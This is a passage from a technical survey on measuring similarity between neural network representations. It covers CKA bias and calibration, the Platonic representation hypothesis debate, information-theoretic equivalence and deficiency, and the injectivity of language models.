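Real activations are spread over fewer directions than random ones, which reduces the bias. According to *From Plato to Aristotle*, if we pair the inputs of two networks at random, the average CKA is exactly √(R₁R₂)/(n − 1), where n is the number of inputs and R₁ and R₂ are the participation ratios of the two sets of activations. For 1,000 inputs and participation ratios of 50, this is only 0.05, however many neurons there are.

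Brain scans are particularly prone to inflated CKA scores because they record many voxels for few images. Murphy and colleagues compared two image classifiers with brain responses to photographs, then repeated the comparison after shuffling the photographs. For magnetic recordings from outside the head, standard CKA was the same with shuffled and correctly matched images. For scans of the visual cortex, it was only slightly higher with the correct matching. In both cases, CKA rose through the layers of the classifiers. Without the shuffled control, a researcher could have mistaken this rise for a finding about vision.

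The debiased estimator leaves out the diagonal. Let K̃ and L̃ be the two kernel matrices with their diagonals set to 0, and let rᵢ and sᵢ be the sums of their i-th rows. The corrected HSIC is

[Σᵢⱼ K̃ᵢⱼL̃ᵢⱼ + (Σrᵢ)(Σsᵢ)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2Σrᵢsᵢ/(n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

The second and third terms do the centring without bringing the diagonal back in. Debiased CKA uses this quantity in its numerator and denominator. The debiased score averages 0 over random pairings, and for 1,000 inputs it typically falls about 0.0014 from 0. Unlike the standard score, it can be negative. In the experiments by Murphy and colleagues, it was 0 for shuffled images, slightly positive for correctly matched brain scans, and 0 for the magnetic recordings.

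### Sampling few neurons, and the centered kernel distance

Recording too few neurons lowers CKA, for the same reason that two networks can have a low CKA when they mix the same features at random. Suppose two brains have identical populations of neurons, each responding to a random mixture of 100 equally variable dimensions. If we record 100 neurons from each brain, CKA is only about 0.50, even with unlimited inputs. With 1,000 neurons from each, it is about 0.91.

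Xiong and colleagues trace this to the terms that compare each network with itself. These terms form CKA's denominator, and they are too large because they include every neuron's product with itself. Leaving out those products corrects each term but does not fully correct CKA, because a ratio of unbiased estimates is generally biased. Xiong and colleagues prove that no unbiased estimator exists for CKA or for the squared Procrustes distance.

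Their centered kernel distance avoids the ratio. Its square is

CKD² = HSIC(K, K) + HSIC(L, L) − 2 HSIC(K, L)

where each kernel matrix is first divided by its number of neurons. Each of the three terms has an unbiased estimator, so their sum does too. Xiong and colleagues also bound the estimate's variance. If M is the number of inputs, N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of neurons, and ε = 1/M + 1/N₁ + 1/N₂, then the variance is less than

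C(CKD² × ε + ε²)

where C depends on how extreme the neurons' activations can be. The rate at which the error shrinks doesn't depend on the dimension of the inputs. Many statistical problems need exponentially more data as the dimension grows, but comparing two networks on photographs need not be harder in this sense than comparing them on simple patterns.

The bound also shows why more images cannot make up for a shortage of neurons. With 100 neurons from each system, ε stays above 0.02 however many images are shown. Xiong and colleagues recommend sampling roughly equal numbers of images and neurons, and experiments with trained networks and recordings from two monkeys supported this. Showing each image once is enough for an unbiased estimate if noise is independent across neurons, but each image must be shown twice if the noise is correlated, as it often is in brains.

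The centered kernel distance has these guarantees, but it changes if we rescale one network. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and don't claim that the distance is a better measure in general. An unbiased estimate is also only as informative as its inputs. If the inputs were all tomatoes and cucumbers, a large enough sample would reliably give a distance of 0 between the colour network and the shape network.

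### What unrelated networks would score

A permutation test gives a baseline for any similarity measure. The researcher shuffles the rows of one activation matrix, so that one network's activations for a photograph of a dog might be paired with the other's for a photograph of a bridge, and recomputes the score. Repeating this many times shows which scores occur when each network's activations keep their geometry but the inputs no longer correspond.

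Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, turn this test into a calibrated score. They set a threshold τ that shuffled data exceed at most 5% of the time, and rescale the observed score s to

max((s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0)

for measures with a maximum of 1. If s is 0.6 and τ is 0.5, the calibrated score is 0.2. This corrects for wide layers. Deep networks need a further correction, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest score. Two networks with 24 and 32 layers offer 768 chances to find a high score by luck. Gröger and colleagues therefore apply the same shuffle to all layers, take the highest score each time, and calibrate against those maxima.

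The coin-toss networks A and B, whose CKA is 0.02, show how much the baseline depends on the sample. With one input for each of the four outcomes, random pairings average 0.34, because one time in three the large toss in A lines up with the large toss in B. With 10,000 inputs spread equally over the outcomes, random pairings average 0.0001, so a score of 0.02 is about 200 times the chance average. Calibration shows only whether a score could be due to chance.

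Shuffling also removes every relationship between the inputs, including those that need no learning. An untrained network that preserves similarities among images will still score above the shuffled baseline, and so will two classifiers that agree only about categories. Tests for further agreement need other baselines, such as an untrained network or a shuffle within each category. Gröger and colleagues note that grouped inputs need restricted shuffles.

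### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The debate over the Platonic representation hypothesis shows most clearly why the baseline matters. The hypothesis is that networks trained on different data, for different purposes and even on different media are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The best-known evidence in the 2024 paper that proposed it came from 1,024 pictures and captions from Wikipedia. Vision models processed the pictures and language models processed the captions. For each pair of models, the researchers took the layers that agreed best and counted how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours the two models shared. More capable language models shared more neighbours with vision models.

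The agreement was modest. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the measurement with the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA and got 0.135, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01. The hypothesis depends more on the upward trend than on the level of agreement.

Gröger and colleagues recalculated the trend for 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for Procrustes distance from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85, because their chance level depends only on the number of neighbours and inputs, not on the width of the network. A version of CKA that counts only short distances showed no agreement after calibration. Gröger and colleagues concluded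 that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them, and called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

### Whether calibration removed a real trend

*From Plato to Aristotle* makes the best case that this conclusion was premature. CKA's chance level is highest for layers that fill many dimensions, which are not necessarily the layers that agree best. But when researchers calibrate the highest score over all layers, the threshold depends on the layers with the highest chance level.

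For example, suppose a small model's best CKA is 0.50 and a larger model's is 0.55, and the best-matching layers have a threshold of 0.10 in both. Calibrating those layers alone gives 0.44 and 0.50, so the score rises with model size. But if other layers raise the overall threshold to 0.30 in the small model and 0.45 in the large one, the calibrated scores are 0.29 and 0.18, so the score falls with model size.

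The paper tested this on four families of language models. The table gives the correlation between model size and the highest CKA with a vision model, averaged over vision models.

| Language models | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in Pythia, where CKA grew faster than the threshold. When the paper instead fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of each network, the calibrated trend kept its direction in all four families. The trend in debiased CKA, whose chance level is 0 for every layer, changed by at most 0.06 under calibration. Convergence in overall geometry therefore remains an open question.

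The defence has weaknesses. Calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum also reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, contrary to the paper's prediction. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families have only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. The neighbour trend survives calibration, but it also depends on clipping, which researchers rarely discuss. The 2024 method clips extreme activations before scaling each activation vector to the same length. With clipping, the correlation with size for BLOOMZ models at middle depth was 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for shared neighbours. Leaving out the clipping is also reasonable, but the correlations then become −1.00 and −0.92.

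### Neighbours, rankings and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* objects that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once. Shared neighbours are local and ignore exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two, the paper used a global measure that ignores exact distances. It connected each model's inputs in a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that joins every point, and counted the links that two models' trees share. The number of shared links also increased with model size after calibration.

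The paper then gave less weight to a shared link or neighbour if the two models disagreed about its length. Under a moderate penalty, which gives a shared pair a weight of 0.39 if its lengths differ by 10%, agreement fell to 39% of its original level for neighbours and 35% for tree links. A stricter penalty must lower the score, so the drop alone proves little. The increase in agreement with model size also flattened at both scales, which is more informative.

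Minimum spanning trees also reflect local structure, though, because they always link each input to its nearest neighbour. *From Plato to Aristotle* found that these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared. The models also shared more of the remaining links than chance would predict, but the paper could not establish that the number of these they share grows with model size.

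Two models might also rank distances the same way, such as which of two pairs is further apart, but stretch them differently. *From Plato to Aristotle* proves that this can happen in a simplified model of contrastive learning, which trains a network to place related items close together. Two training objectives led to the same ranking but different distances, and CKA stayed below 1 however much data there was. But this doesn't explain the gap between real vision and language models. After fitting a straight line between the two sets of squared distances, the paper allowed any curve that preserves the ranking. This explained only about 0.1% more of the mismatch, so the rankings themselves differ.

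### Larger collections and better captions

Among 1,024 pictures, an item's ten nearest neighbours may not be very close to it. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million, the share of neighbours that vision and language models had in common fell from 0.135 to 0.008. For pairs of models for the same medium, the share stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. With more pictures to choose from, a vision model might match a car with another in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with one about the same make of car.

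When the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the collection, agreement stayed stable as the collection grew. Similarly, among a million pictures, the trend with capability disappeared for ten neighbours but returned for 1% of the collection. The original evidence therefore concerns broad groupings. However, *From Plato to Aristotle* points out that ten neighbours out of 15 million test much finer distinctions than ten out of 1,024, so the fall in agreement is at least partly due to a change in what the researchers measured.

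Koepke and colleagues also compared models on ImageNet photographs with detailed captions. CKA between vision and language models reached 83–92% of its level between vision models, but RSA reached only 51–58%. Three components accounted for 80% of the weight in CKA. When the group kept only these three, RSA between vision and language models was 0.75, and it fell to 0.55 as they restored the rest. CKA again mostly reflected coarse structure. Within single ImageNet classes, however, RSA reached 77–85% of its level between vision models, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the two kinds of model share only broad categories.

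When they measured capability with tests of reasoning and knowledge, they also found that recent language models no longer followed the 2024 trend. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute much of this to the short, noisy captions on Wikipedia. Across 21 language models, the correlation between shared neighbours and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed captions written by people. Calibration did not change the second figure, and the correlation was still 0.59 after a language model shortened the detailed captions to a tenth of their length. Caption quality evidently matters more than length. Scores on a test of mathematical reasoning did not correlate significantly with agreement, so any convergence may be tied more to knowledge of the visible world than to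 general capability.

Greater agreement between representations does not always mean better models, even in a simple setting. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, analysed pairs of linear networks trained on separate noisy samples of the same task. When the signal is five times as strong as the noise, their formula gives a correlation between the two representations of 0.42 with 0.7 training examples per input dimension, 0 with one example, and 0.83 with two. They also found that stronger agreement did not always come with better performance on new data in nonlinear networks.

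A defender of the hypothesis can reply that it predicts where models are heading, so a low score today doesn't refute it, and that the trend persists with good captions. A caption also leaves out much of what a picture shows, and a vision model and a language model cannot agree fully if they receive different information, a limit the 2024 paper anticipated. Koepke and colleagues tested whether more detailed captions would increase agreement by lengthening them to 500 words. Agreement stopped rising at between 100 and 250 words and remained well below that between two vision models. But they mostly varied the language model while holding the vision model fixed, and left open what happens when both improve together.

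Herbst and colleagues found that separately trained vision and language models shared just over 0.3 of their nearest neighbours on well-captioned pictures, more than CLIP's image and text networks, which were trained together to match. Even two models for the same medium, such as two vision models given the same pictures, shared only about 0.5.

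## Similarity defined by the information encoded

CKA and measures based on shared neighbours both depend on where a network places its inputs. Under a definition based on information, similarity depends only on what an observer with unlimited computing power could work out about the input from each representation.

### When neither representation adds anything

Almudévar and Ortega count two representations Z₁ and Z₂ of an input X as equivalent when

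I(X;Z₂|Z₁) = 0 and I(X;Z₁|Z₂) = 0

The first equation means that an observer who already has Z₁ would learn nothing more about the input from Z₂. The second means the same with Z₁ and Z₂ swapped. Together, the equations define informational equivalence. The paper calls this "representational similarity", though it specifies in a footnote that the term means perfect equivalence and not a matter of degree.

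They express the condition in terms of Markov blankets. A variable B is a Markov blanket between A and C if, once we know B, we learn nothing more about C from A. Suppose a reporter writes an article about an accident using one witness as the only source. The witness's account is then a Markov blanket between the article and the accident, because anyone who has heard the witness learns nothing more about the accident from the article. Two representations are equivalent if each is a Markov blanket between the other and the input.

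Most trained networks are deterministic, so they always give the same activations for the same input. I(X;Z₂|Z₁) then equals H(Z₂|Z₁), the uncertainty about the second representation that remains after observing the first, and it is zero only if the first determines the second. Two deterministic networks are therefore equivalent when any two inputs that produce the same activations in either network also do so in the other.

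Both equations are necessary. A layer that receives all its input from the layer before it cannot contain information that the earlier layer lacks, so one of the equations holds automatically. The other fails if the later layer discards information, as a ReLU does when it turns several negative values into 0. CKA gives the same score in either order, so it cannot show which of two layers has lost information.

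Comparing the total information in each representation is not enough either. An observer can receive the two representations in either order and ends up with the same information, so

I(X;Z₁) + I(X;Z₂|Z₁) = I(X;Z₂) + I(X;Z₁|Z₂)

If the two totals are equal, the two conditional terms are too, but they need not be zero. For the networks that each keep a different coin toss, all four terms are 1 bit.

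Equivalence extends to every property the input determines, such as whether a photograph shows a dog. If neither Z₁ nor Z₂ adds information about the whole input to the other, neither adds information about such a property, so an unlimited observer could predict the property equally well from either. Networks can be equivalent for one task without being equivalent for the whole input.

### Two codes for two bits

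Suppose the input is two independent bits, a and b, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. One network has two neurons, whose outputs are a and b. Another has a single neuron, whose output is ab + 0.1a.

| a | b | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | (1, 1) | 1.1 |
| +1 | −1 | (1, −1) | −0.9 |
| −1 | +1 | (−1, 1) | −1.1 |
| −1 | −1 | (−1, −1) | 0.9 |

The second network produces a different number for each input, so either network identifies both bits, and the two are informationally equivalent.

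Every neuron averages zero, so we can again calculate linear CKA from the squared covariances between neurons. The covariance of a with the second network's neuron is the average of a(ab + 0.1a) = b + 0.1, which is 0.1. The covariance of b with that neuron is the average of b(ab + 0.1a) = a + 0.1ab, which is 0. The numerator is therefore 0.1² + 0² = 0.01.

The first network's two neurons are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, so the same sum for that network with itself is 2. The second network's neuron has a variance of 1.01, so its sum is 1.01² = 1.0201. Then

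CKA = 0.01 / √(2 × 1.0201) = 0.007

The score is low because nearly all the variance in the second network comes from ab, which is uncorrelated with both a and b. Replacing 0.1 with a small enough positive number would bring the score as close to 0 as we like, and the networks would remain equivalent.

Now compare a network that records (10a, b) with one that records only 10a. These are the earlier networks A and C with every activation centred and doubled, so the score is the same:

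CKA = 10,000 / √(10,001 × 10,000) = 0.99995

Rounded to two decimal places, this value is 1.00, even though the second network has lost b completely. An observer who has 10a would gain a full bit from the first network.

Therefore, neither a high CKA nor informational equivalence implies the other. Raising the threshold for a high score doesn't help, because replacing 10a with 100a gives a CKA of 0.999999995 even though the second network still lacks b.

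### What a CKA of exactly 1 implies

A CKA score of exactly 1, however, means that one kernel matrix is a positive multiple of the other, because CKA is the cosine between them. After centring and rescaling, every pair of inputs then has the same dot product in both networks. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) proves that a linear map then takes each activation vector in one network to the corresponding vector in the other. The paper states this result for any set of matched vectors.

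The reason is short. Let vᵢ and wᵢ be the two networks' activation vectors for input i. A linear map from the vᵢ to the wᵢ exists unless some weighted sum Σaᵢvᵢ is zero while Σaᵢwᵢ is not. But the squared length of a weighted sum depends only on dot products:

‖Σaᵢwᵢ‖² = Σᵢⱼ aᵢaⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ) = Σᵢⱼ aᵢaⱼ(vᵢ·vⱼ) = ‖Σaᵢvᵢ‖²

If one sum is zero, so is the other. The map also preserves lengths and angles, so it is a rotation or reflection (after adding silent neurons to the smaller network if the sizes differ). Williams and colleagues' angular Procrustes distance is 0 under the same condition. CKA and Procrustes therefore give perfect scores to the same pairs of representations and differ only in how they score imperfect matches.

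A CKA of exactly 1 implies that two networks' representations are informationally equivalent on the sampled inputs, because we can calculate either network's activations from the other's. It also implies that the representations have the same shape, which informational equivalence doesn't require. For example, (a, b) and ab + 0.1a are equivalent but have different shapes.

The guarantee may not extend to other inputs. Yamins and Nayebi point out that a score from a finite sample "certifies only the sampled representations" unless the sample is rich enough to determine what the networks do across the whole task. For example, the network that detects colour and the one that detects shape have a CKA of 1 on tomatoes and cucumbers, but adding green apples to the sample would reveal the difference between them.

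### Simulating one representation from another

The statistician David Blackwell studied a related comparison in the early 1950s. He asked when one experiment is at least as useful as another, whatever decision a person has to make. Applied to representations, his criterion is that Z₁ is at least as informative as Z₂ if someone who sees only Z₁ could simulate Z₂. The simulation may use random numbers, but for every input it must produce each possible value of Z₂ with the correct probability.

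Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, explain why Z₁ is at least as useful as Z₂ for any decision if Z₂ can be simulated from Z₁. Anyone who would have based a decision on Z₂ can simulate it from Z₁ and follow the same rule, with the same expected result. Blackwell's theorem adds the converse, which is harder to prove. If Z₁ does at least as well as Z₂ in every decision problem, then Z₁ can simulate Z₂.

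Two representations are equivalent in Blackwell's sense if each can simulate the other, but often neither can. For example, a network that keeps only the first of two coin tosses cannot simulate one that keeps only the second, or vice versa, so Blackwell's order ranks neither above the other. According to *Unique Informations and Deficiencies* (Banerjee, Olbrich and colleagues, 2018), most pairs of variables are incomparable in this way.

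For deterministic networks, Blackwell's criterion agrees with Almudévar and Ortega's, since Z₁ can simulate Z₂ perfectly only if it determines Z₂. With noise, the two criteria can differ. Suppose we run a noisy network twice on the same coin toss, with independent noise, and each run outputs the correct result three times out of four. The two outputs have the same probabilities for each input, so each can simulate the other, and Blackwell's criterion treats them as equivalent. But the first output carries 0.19 bits about the toss, and the second adds another 0.14, because two outputs that agree are stronger evidence than one. The two runs are therefore not equivalent under the definition based on conditional information.

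*Transitional Conditional Independence* (2021) explains why Blackwell's order is weaker than conditional independence. Blackwell's order requires only that some random process could turn one representation into the other. Conditional independence depends on the actual joint distribution of the two, including whether they share noise. Blackwell's order therefore seems better for testing whether two noisy networks have learned the same thing, while conditional independence is better for testing whether a second reading adds information to the first.

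Banerjee and colleagues split conditional information into two parts. Unique information is what one representation provides that the other could not simulate, and synergistic information is available only to an observer who has both. In the extreme case, one code is a random bit unrelated to the input, and the other is the input bit, flipped whenever the random bit is 1. Neither code alone carries any information about the input, so Blackwell's order treats them as equivalent. The two together determine the input, so each adds one full bit of synergistic information to the other.

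Blackwell's order also shows that comparing totals establishes little. Rauh and colleagues give an example in which the input has three states, with probabilities 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4. An agent earns 1 for correctly reporting the second or third state and nothing when the input is in the first. The table shows how often each of two codes reads 0.

| Input state | Code 1 reads 0 | Code 2 reads 0 |
|---|---|---|
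| First | 2/3 | Always |
| Second | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Third | Never | Never |

Code 2 carries more information about the input than Code 1 (0.66 bits versus 0.31), but the agent's average reward is lower with Code 2 (0.375 versus 0.5). Much of the information in Code 2 is about the first state, where the agent's choice doesn't affect its reward.

### How much is missing

Informational equivalence is all or nothing. If one network distinguishes all of a million equally likely photographs and another confuses just two of them, the networks are not equivalent, even though the first encodes only 0.000002 bits more than the second. We therefore need a measure of how far two representations are from equivalence.

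In 1964 the statistician Lucien Le Cam introduced deficiency, which measures how badly the best simulation fails. Darrin, Formont and colleagues (2024), in *When is an Embedder More Promising than Another?*, apply it to embedders, models that turn text or molecules into lists of numbers. The deficiency of Z₁ relative to Z₂ is

δ(Z₁ → Z₂) = min over M of the average over inputs of ‖M(Z₁) − Z₂‖

where M is any random procedure that takes Z₁ as its input, and the double bars denote total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The deficiency is 0 for a perfect simulation and cannot exceed 1.

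To simulate (10a, b) from 10a, we have to guess b. The guess is right half the time, so the deficiency is 1/2. The deficiency in the other direction is 0, because we can ignore b. Changing the scale of either neuron doesn't change these values. For the network that confuses two photographs out of a million, the deficiency is one in a million.

Darrin and colleagues show that, on any classification task, the lowest achievable error rate with Z₁ exceeds the lowest with Z₂ by at most δ(Z₁ → Z₂). Using 10a instead of (10a, b) can therefore raise this error rate by at most 50 percentage points, and it rises by exactly that much when the task is to report b. Van Rooyen and Williamson (2014) prove in *Le Cam meets LeCun* that, with suitably scaled losses, the larger of the two deficiencies equals the greatest gap in performance over all decision problems.

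Conditional information gives a similar but looser guarantee. Banerjee and colleagues define a version of deficiency in bits that never exceeds the corresponding conditional information. Their results imply that if Z₂ adds ε bits to Z₁ about the input, then using Z₁ instead of Z₂ raises the error rate on any task by at most √(ε ln 2 / 2). For 0.01 bits, this is about 6 percentage points. Small violations of Almudévar and Ortega's equations can therefore raise an unlimited observer's error rate only slightly, whatever the task. No CKA threshold below 1 gives such a guarantee.

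The guarantee concerns average loss, which may not be enough for safety. *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (2026) distinguishes average risk from the requirement that a single choice be good enough in every state that produces the same observation. If the two photographs that the representation confuses show a red and a green traffic light, the average loss is tiny, but no single action is right for both.

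Van Rooyen and Williamson also use deficiency to compare a representation with the raw input. If a decoder can reconstruct the input from the representation with some probability of error, then basing decisions on the representation instead of the input increases the expected loss by at most that probability times the largest possible loss. These bounds add up across layers. If decoders fail to reconstruct the inputs of three successive layers 1%, 2% and 3% of the time, using the last layer's output increases the expected loss by at most 6% of the largest possible loss.

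Deficiency is hard to estimate from real activations, so Darrin and colleagues replace it with information sufficiency. They fit a flexible model, a mixture of Gaussians, to one embedder's outputs and measure how much the model's uncertainty falls when it is also given another embedder's outputs. An embedder's overall score is its median score for predicting each of the others. Ranking embedders this way requires no labels, yet the rankings had rank correlations with performance on labelled tasks of 0.90 over 56 language tasks and 0.94 over 31 molecular ones.

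The proxy measures how much one embedder can predict about another's outputs, while deficiency measures how much it fails to predict. Suppose an embedder predicts 6 of the 10 bits in a second embedder's outputs and both bits in a third's. It scores higher on the second, although it can simulate only the third. The strong correlations show that the score is useful for choosing an embedder, but not that any two embedders are equivalent.

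Fosse, Béchet and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Deficiency for Task Inclusion Estimation*, use the same proxy to test whether one task includes another. They fine-tune a language model on each task and treat task V as part of task U if U's activations predict V's better than V's predict U's. The method largely recovers the order linguists would expect among standard language-processing tasks. But mutual information is the same in both directions, so a difference between directions must come from what the models fitted to predict one set of activations from the other can and cannot capture, and the result depends on the choice of those models.

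### Measures for noisy representations

Murphy, Dillavou and Bassett (2024), in *Comparing the information content of probabilistic representation spaces*, take a more practical approach. (This is a different group from the Murphy and colleagues who studied bias in CKA.) They start from two measures for comparing clusterings, which sort inputs into groups. If U and V are two such groupings, the normalised mutual information (NMI) and the variation of information (VI) are

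NMI = I(U;V) / √(H(U)H(V))

VI = H(U) + H(V) − 2I(U;V)

A deterministic representation also groups inputs that have the same activations. For such representations, VI equals I(X;U|V) + I(X;V|U), the sum of the two quantities that Almudévar and Ortega require to be zero. VI therefore measures how far U and V are from meeting that condition. The table applies both measures to the two-bit codes.

| Codes | Linear CKA | NMI | VI (bits) |
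|---|---|---|---|
| (a, b) and ab + 0.1a | 0.007 | 1 | 0 |
| (10a, b) and (a, 10b) | 0.02 | 1 | 0 |
| (10a, b) and 10a | 0.99995 | 0.71 | 1 |
| a and b | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Some networks are noisy by design. A variational autoencoder (VAE), which learns to compress and reconstruct inputs, encodes each input as a probability distribution, usually a Gaussian, and draws a random point from it. The entropy of such a code includes the noise as well as the information about the input. For the network that reports a coin toss correctly three times out of four, the entropy of a reading is 1 bit, but two independent readings of the same toss share only 0.046 bits. The original NMI between the network and itself would then be 0.046.

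Murphy and colleagues correct this by replacing H(U) with I(U;U′), where U′ is a second, independent reading from the same network, and doing the same for V. Any noisy network then has an NMI of 1 and a VI of 0 with itself, which agrees with Blackwell's criterion. Deterministic codes keep their old values because their two readings are identical, so I(U;U′) equals H(U).

Noise also makes scale matter again. If we add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to every neuron, (a, b) still carries almost 2 bits, but ab + 0.1a carries only about 1.16, because an observer can no longer reliably tell 0.9 from 1.1. The NMI between the two codes falls to 0.81, and the VI rises to 0.71 bits. Unlike CKA, NMI and VI are affected by a difference in scale only to the extent that noise hides information.

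The corrected measures also have weaknesses. NMI can be high even when two representations carry very different amounts of information. The unreliable reading of the coin toss has an NMI of 0.88 with a perfect reading, although it carries only 0.19 bits. As the reading becomes less reliable, the NMI levels off near 0.85. VI shows the difference more clearly here, at 0.67 bits.

VI, however, can violate the triangle inequality when codes are noisy. Murphy and colleagues give a counterexample, restated here with two coin tosses. One code encodes the result of the first toss, another encodes the result of the second, and a third encodes the result of a toss chosen at random, along with which toss it was. The third code is 0.5 bits from each of the first two, but the first two are 2 bits from each other.

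### Estimating shared information

The information that two noisy codes share is hard to measure directly. But the noise in one code is independent of the noise in the other once the input is fixed, so

I(U;V) = I(X;U) + I(X;V) − I(X;U,V)

Each term on the right measures information about the input, which is easier to estimate because the network provides the distribution for every input. One method draws an input and a random point from its distribution, then divides the point's probability under that distribution by its average probability across the distributions for all inputs in the dataset. The estimate is the average logarithm of this ratio over many draws.

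A faster method measures how much the distributions for each pair of inputs overlap. The Bhattacharyya coefficient, BC = ∫√(p(z)q(z))dz, is 1 for two identical distributions and 0 for two that never overlap. With N inputs,

I(X;U) ≥ −(1/N) Σᵢ log₂[(1/N) Σⱼ BCᵢⱼ]

For a noiseless code that records only a, each of the four inputs overlaps completely with itself and one other. Every row of the table of coefficients therefore averages 1/2, which gives 1 bit. We combine two codes by multiplying their tables entry by entry. For a and b, this leaves each input overlapping only with itself, so every row averages 1/4, which gives 2 bits. The shared information is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, as it should be.

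Like CKA's kernel matrix, this table contains similarities between inputs, but its entries show how easily an observer could confuse two inputs. The method can measure at most log₂ N bits for N inputs, or about 10 bits for 1,000 images. Each information estimate is a lower bound, but NMI and VI combine several estimates by subtraction and division, so their values are not bounds.

Murphy and colleagues first tested the measures on nine artificial codes for 64 inputs. The fast estimates closely matched the slower ones and took about a hundredth of the time. As an independent check, they trained a classifier on each code to identify the input and compared the classifiers' predictions. VI ranked the pairs of codes much as this comparison did. Linear CKA did not detect the similar information in three codes that arranged the inputs along differently shaped paths. Replacing the dot products in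 CKA with Bhattacharyya coefficients gave results close to those of NMI. Much of CKA's difficulty in this test therefore came from how it measures similarity between inputs.

### Information in trained autoencoders

They then looked for information that recurs across training runs by comparing every dimension with every other within groups of 50 VAEs, each with ten dimensions. On a dataset of simple shapes, the VAEs divided information among their dimensions inconsistently when the penalty on the amount they encoded was weak, apart from several dimensions that recorded size. With a stronger penalty, dimensions for horizontal position, vertical position and size appeared repeatedly.

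On pictures of cars, the strongly penalised models repeatedly learned the same seven pieces of information. Several of these combined the camera's position with features of the car, so they did not match the dataset's labels. Comparing the information in two representations directly reveals this consistency, which a researcher who only checked each dimension against the labels would have missed.

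In another experiment, Murphy and colleagues merged the codes of several weak networks. Each network had to represent hue, which runs in a circle, on a single line, so it broke the circle somewhere. The researchers adjusted a new two-dimensional code to maximise its average similarity to the weak ones. With NMI or VI as the similarity measure, they recovered the circle more accurately as they added networks. When they maximised mutual information alone, the points scattered until none overlapped. That code carried as much information as possible because it kept every input distinct, but it no longer showed which hues were close to each other.

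The same problem can affect comparisons of whole networks. On pictures of toys, no model captured more than about 80% of the information needed to identify an image, so the measures could reveal real differences between training runs. On pictures of cars, most models kept almost all of the nearly 18,000 images distinct, so their information content was trivially the same, whatever else they had learned.

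## Why total information can fail to tell networks apart

The problem seen in the autoencoders trained on pictures of cars also arises in other networks. In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues rejected mutual information as a way to compare representations. Their clearest example was an unusual class of networks in which every layer carries all the information about the input, but the same objection applies to the language models in use today.

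### Invertible networks

Mutual information stays the same under any invertible transformation, linear or not. Kornblith's group argued that this makes it unhelpful for comparing networks, for two reasons. First, if two networks are deterministic, the information their representations share cannot exceed the information either one shares with the input. By this measure, a layer is therefore at least as similar to the input as to any layer of another network. Second, some networks are invertible by design, so any layer determines the input exactly. The mutual information between any two layers of such a network equals the entropy of the input, whatever the layers compute.

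One way to build an invertible layer is to split the activations into two halves, u and v, and output u and v + f(u). The function f can be a neural network. To undo the layer, we calculate f(u) from the first half and subtract it from the second. This works whether f has trained or random weights.

Conditional mutual information doesn't help here. In an invertible network, anyone who knows one layer can work out the input, and from the input every other layer, so no layer adds information to another. All invertible networks are therefore informationally equivalent.

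Most networks are not designed to be invertible, and standard components other than ReLUs can also discard information. Layer normalisation, which transformers use to keep activations at a standard scale, can give the same output for two activation vectors that differ only in length. One might reasonably expect a network with dozens of such layers to lose some information about its input.

### Why language models keep prompts distinct

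Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that decoder-only transformers, the design behind most current language models, almost never give two different prompts the same internal state. These models read a prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Only the activations at the last token depend on the whole prompt, and the model uses them to predict the next token. The theorem covers models whose initial weights come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and which then train for any finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. With probability 1, the map from prompts to last-token states in such a model is injective, meaning that no two prompts that fit in its context window give the same state.

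The result is less surprising than it sounds, because there are only finitely many prompts and their states lie in a continuous space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Layer normalisation could merge two vectors that differ only in length, but two prompts are extremely unlikely to produce such a pair.

The proof has three steps. Let h(θ) be the squared distance between the last-token states of two given prompts, where θ denotes all the model's weights. The prompts collide when h(θ) = 0.

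The first step is to show that h is analytic, meaning that near every point it equals a convergent power series. Transformers consist of sums, products, exponentials, divisions by positive square roots and smooth activation functions. These are all analytic, and so are their combinations. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, θ² − 1 is zero only at 1 and −1, and a number drawn from a bell curve has no chance of being exactly either one.

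The second step shows that h is not zero everywhere by finding one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts. If the prompts differ in their last token, we can make the last state depend only on that token and its position. If they first differ earlier, we can set one attention head to copy information from that position to the last one. Randomly chosen weights therefore separate the two prompts with probability 1, and because there are finitely many pairs of prompts, they separate all pairs at once with the same probability.

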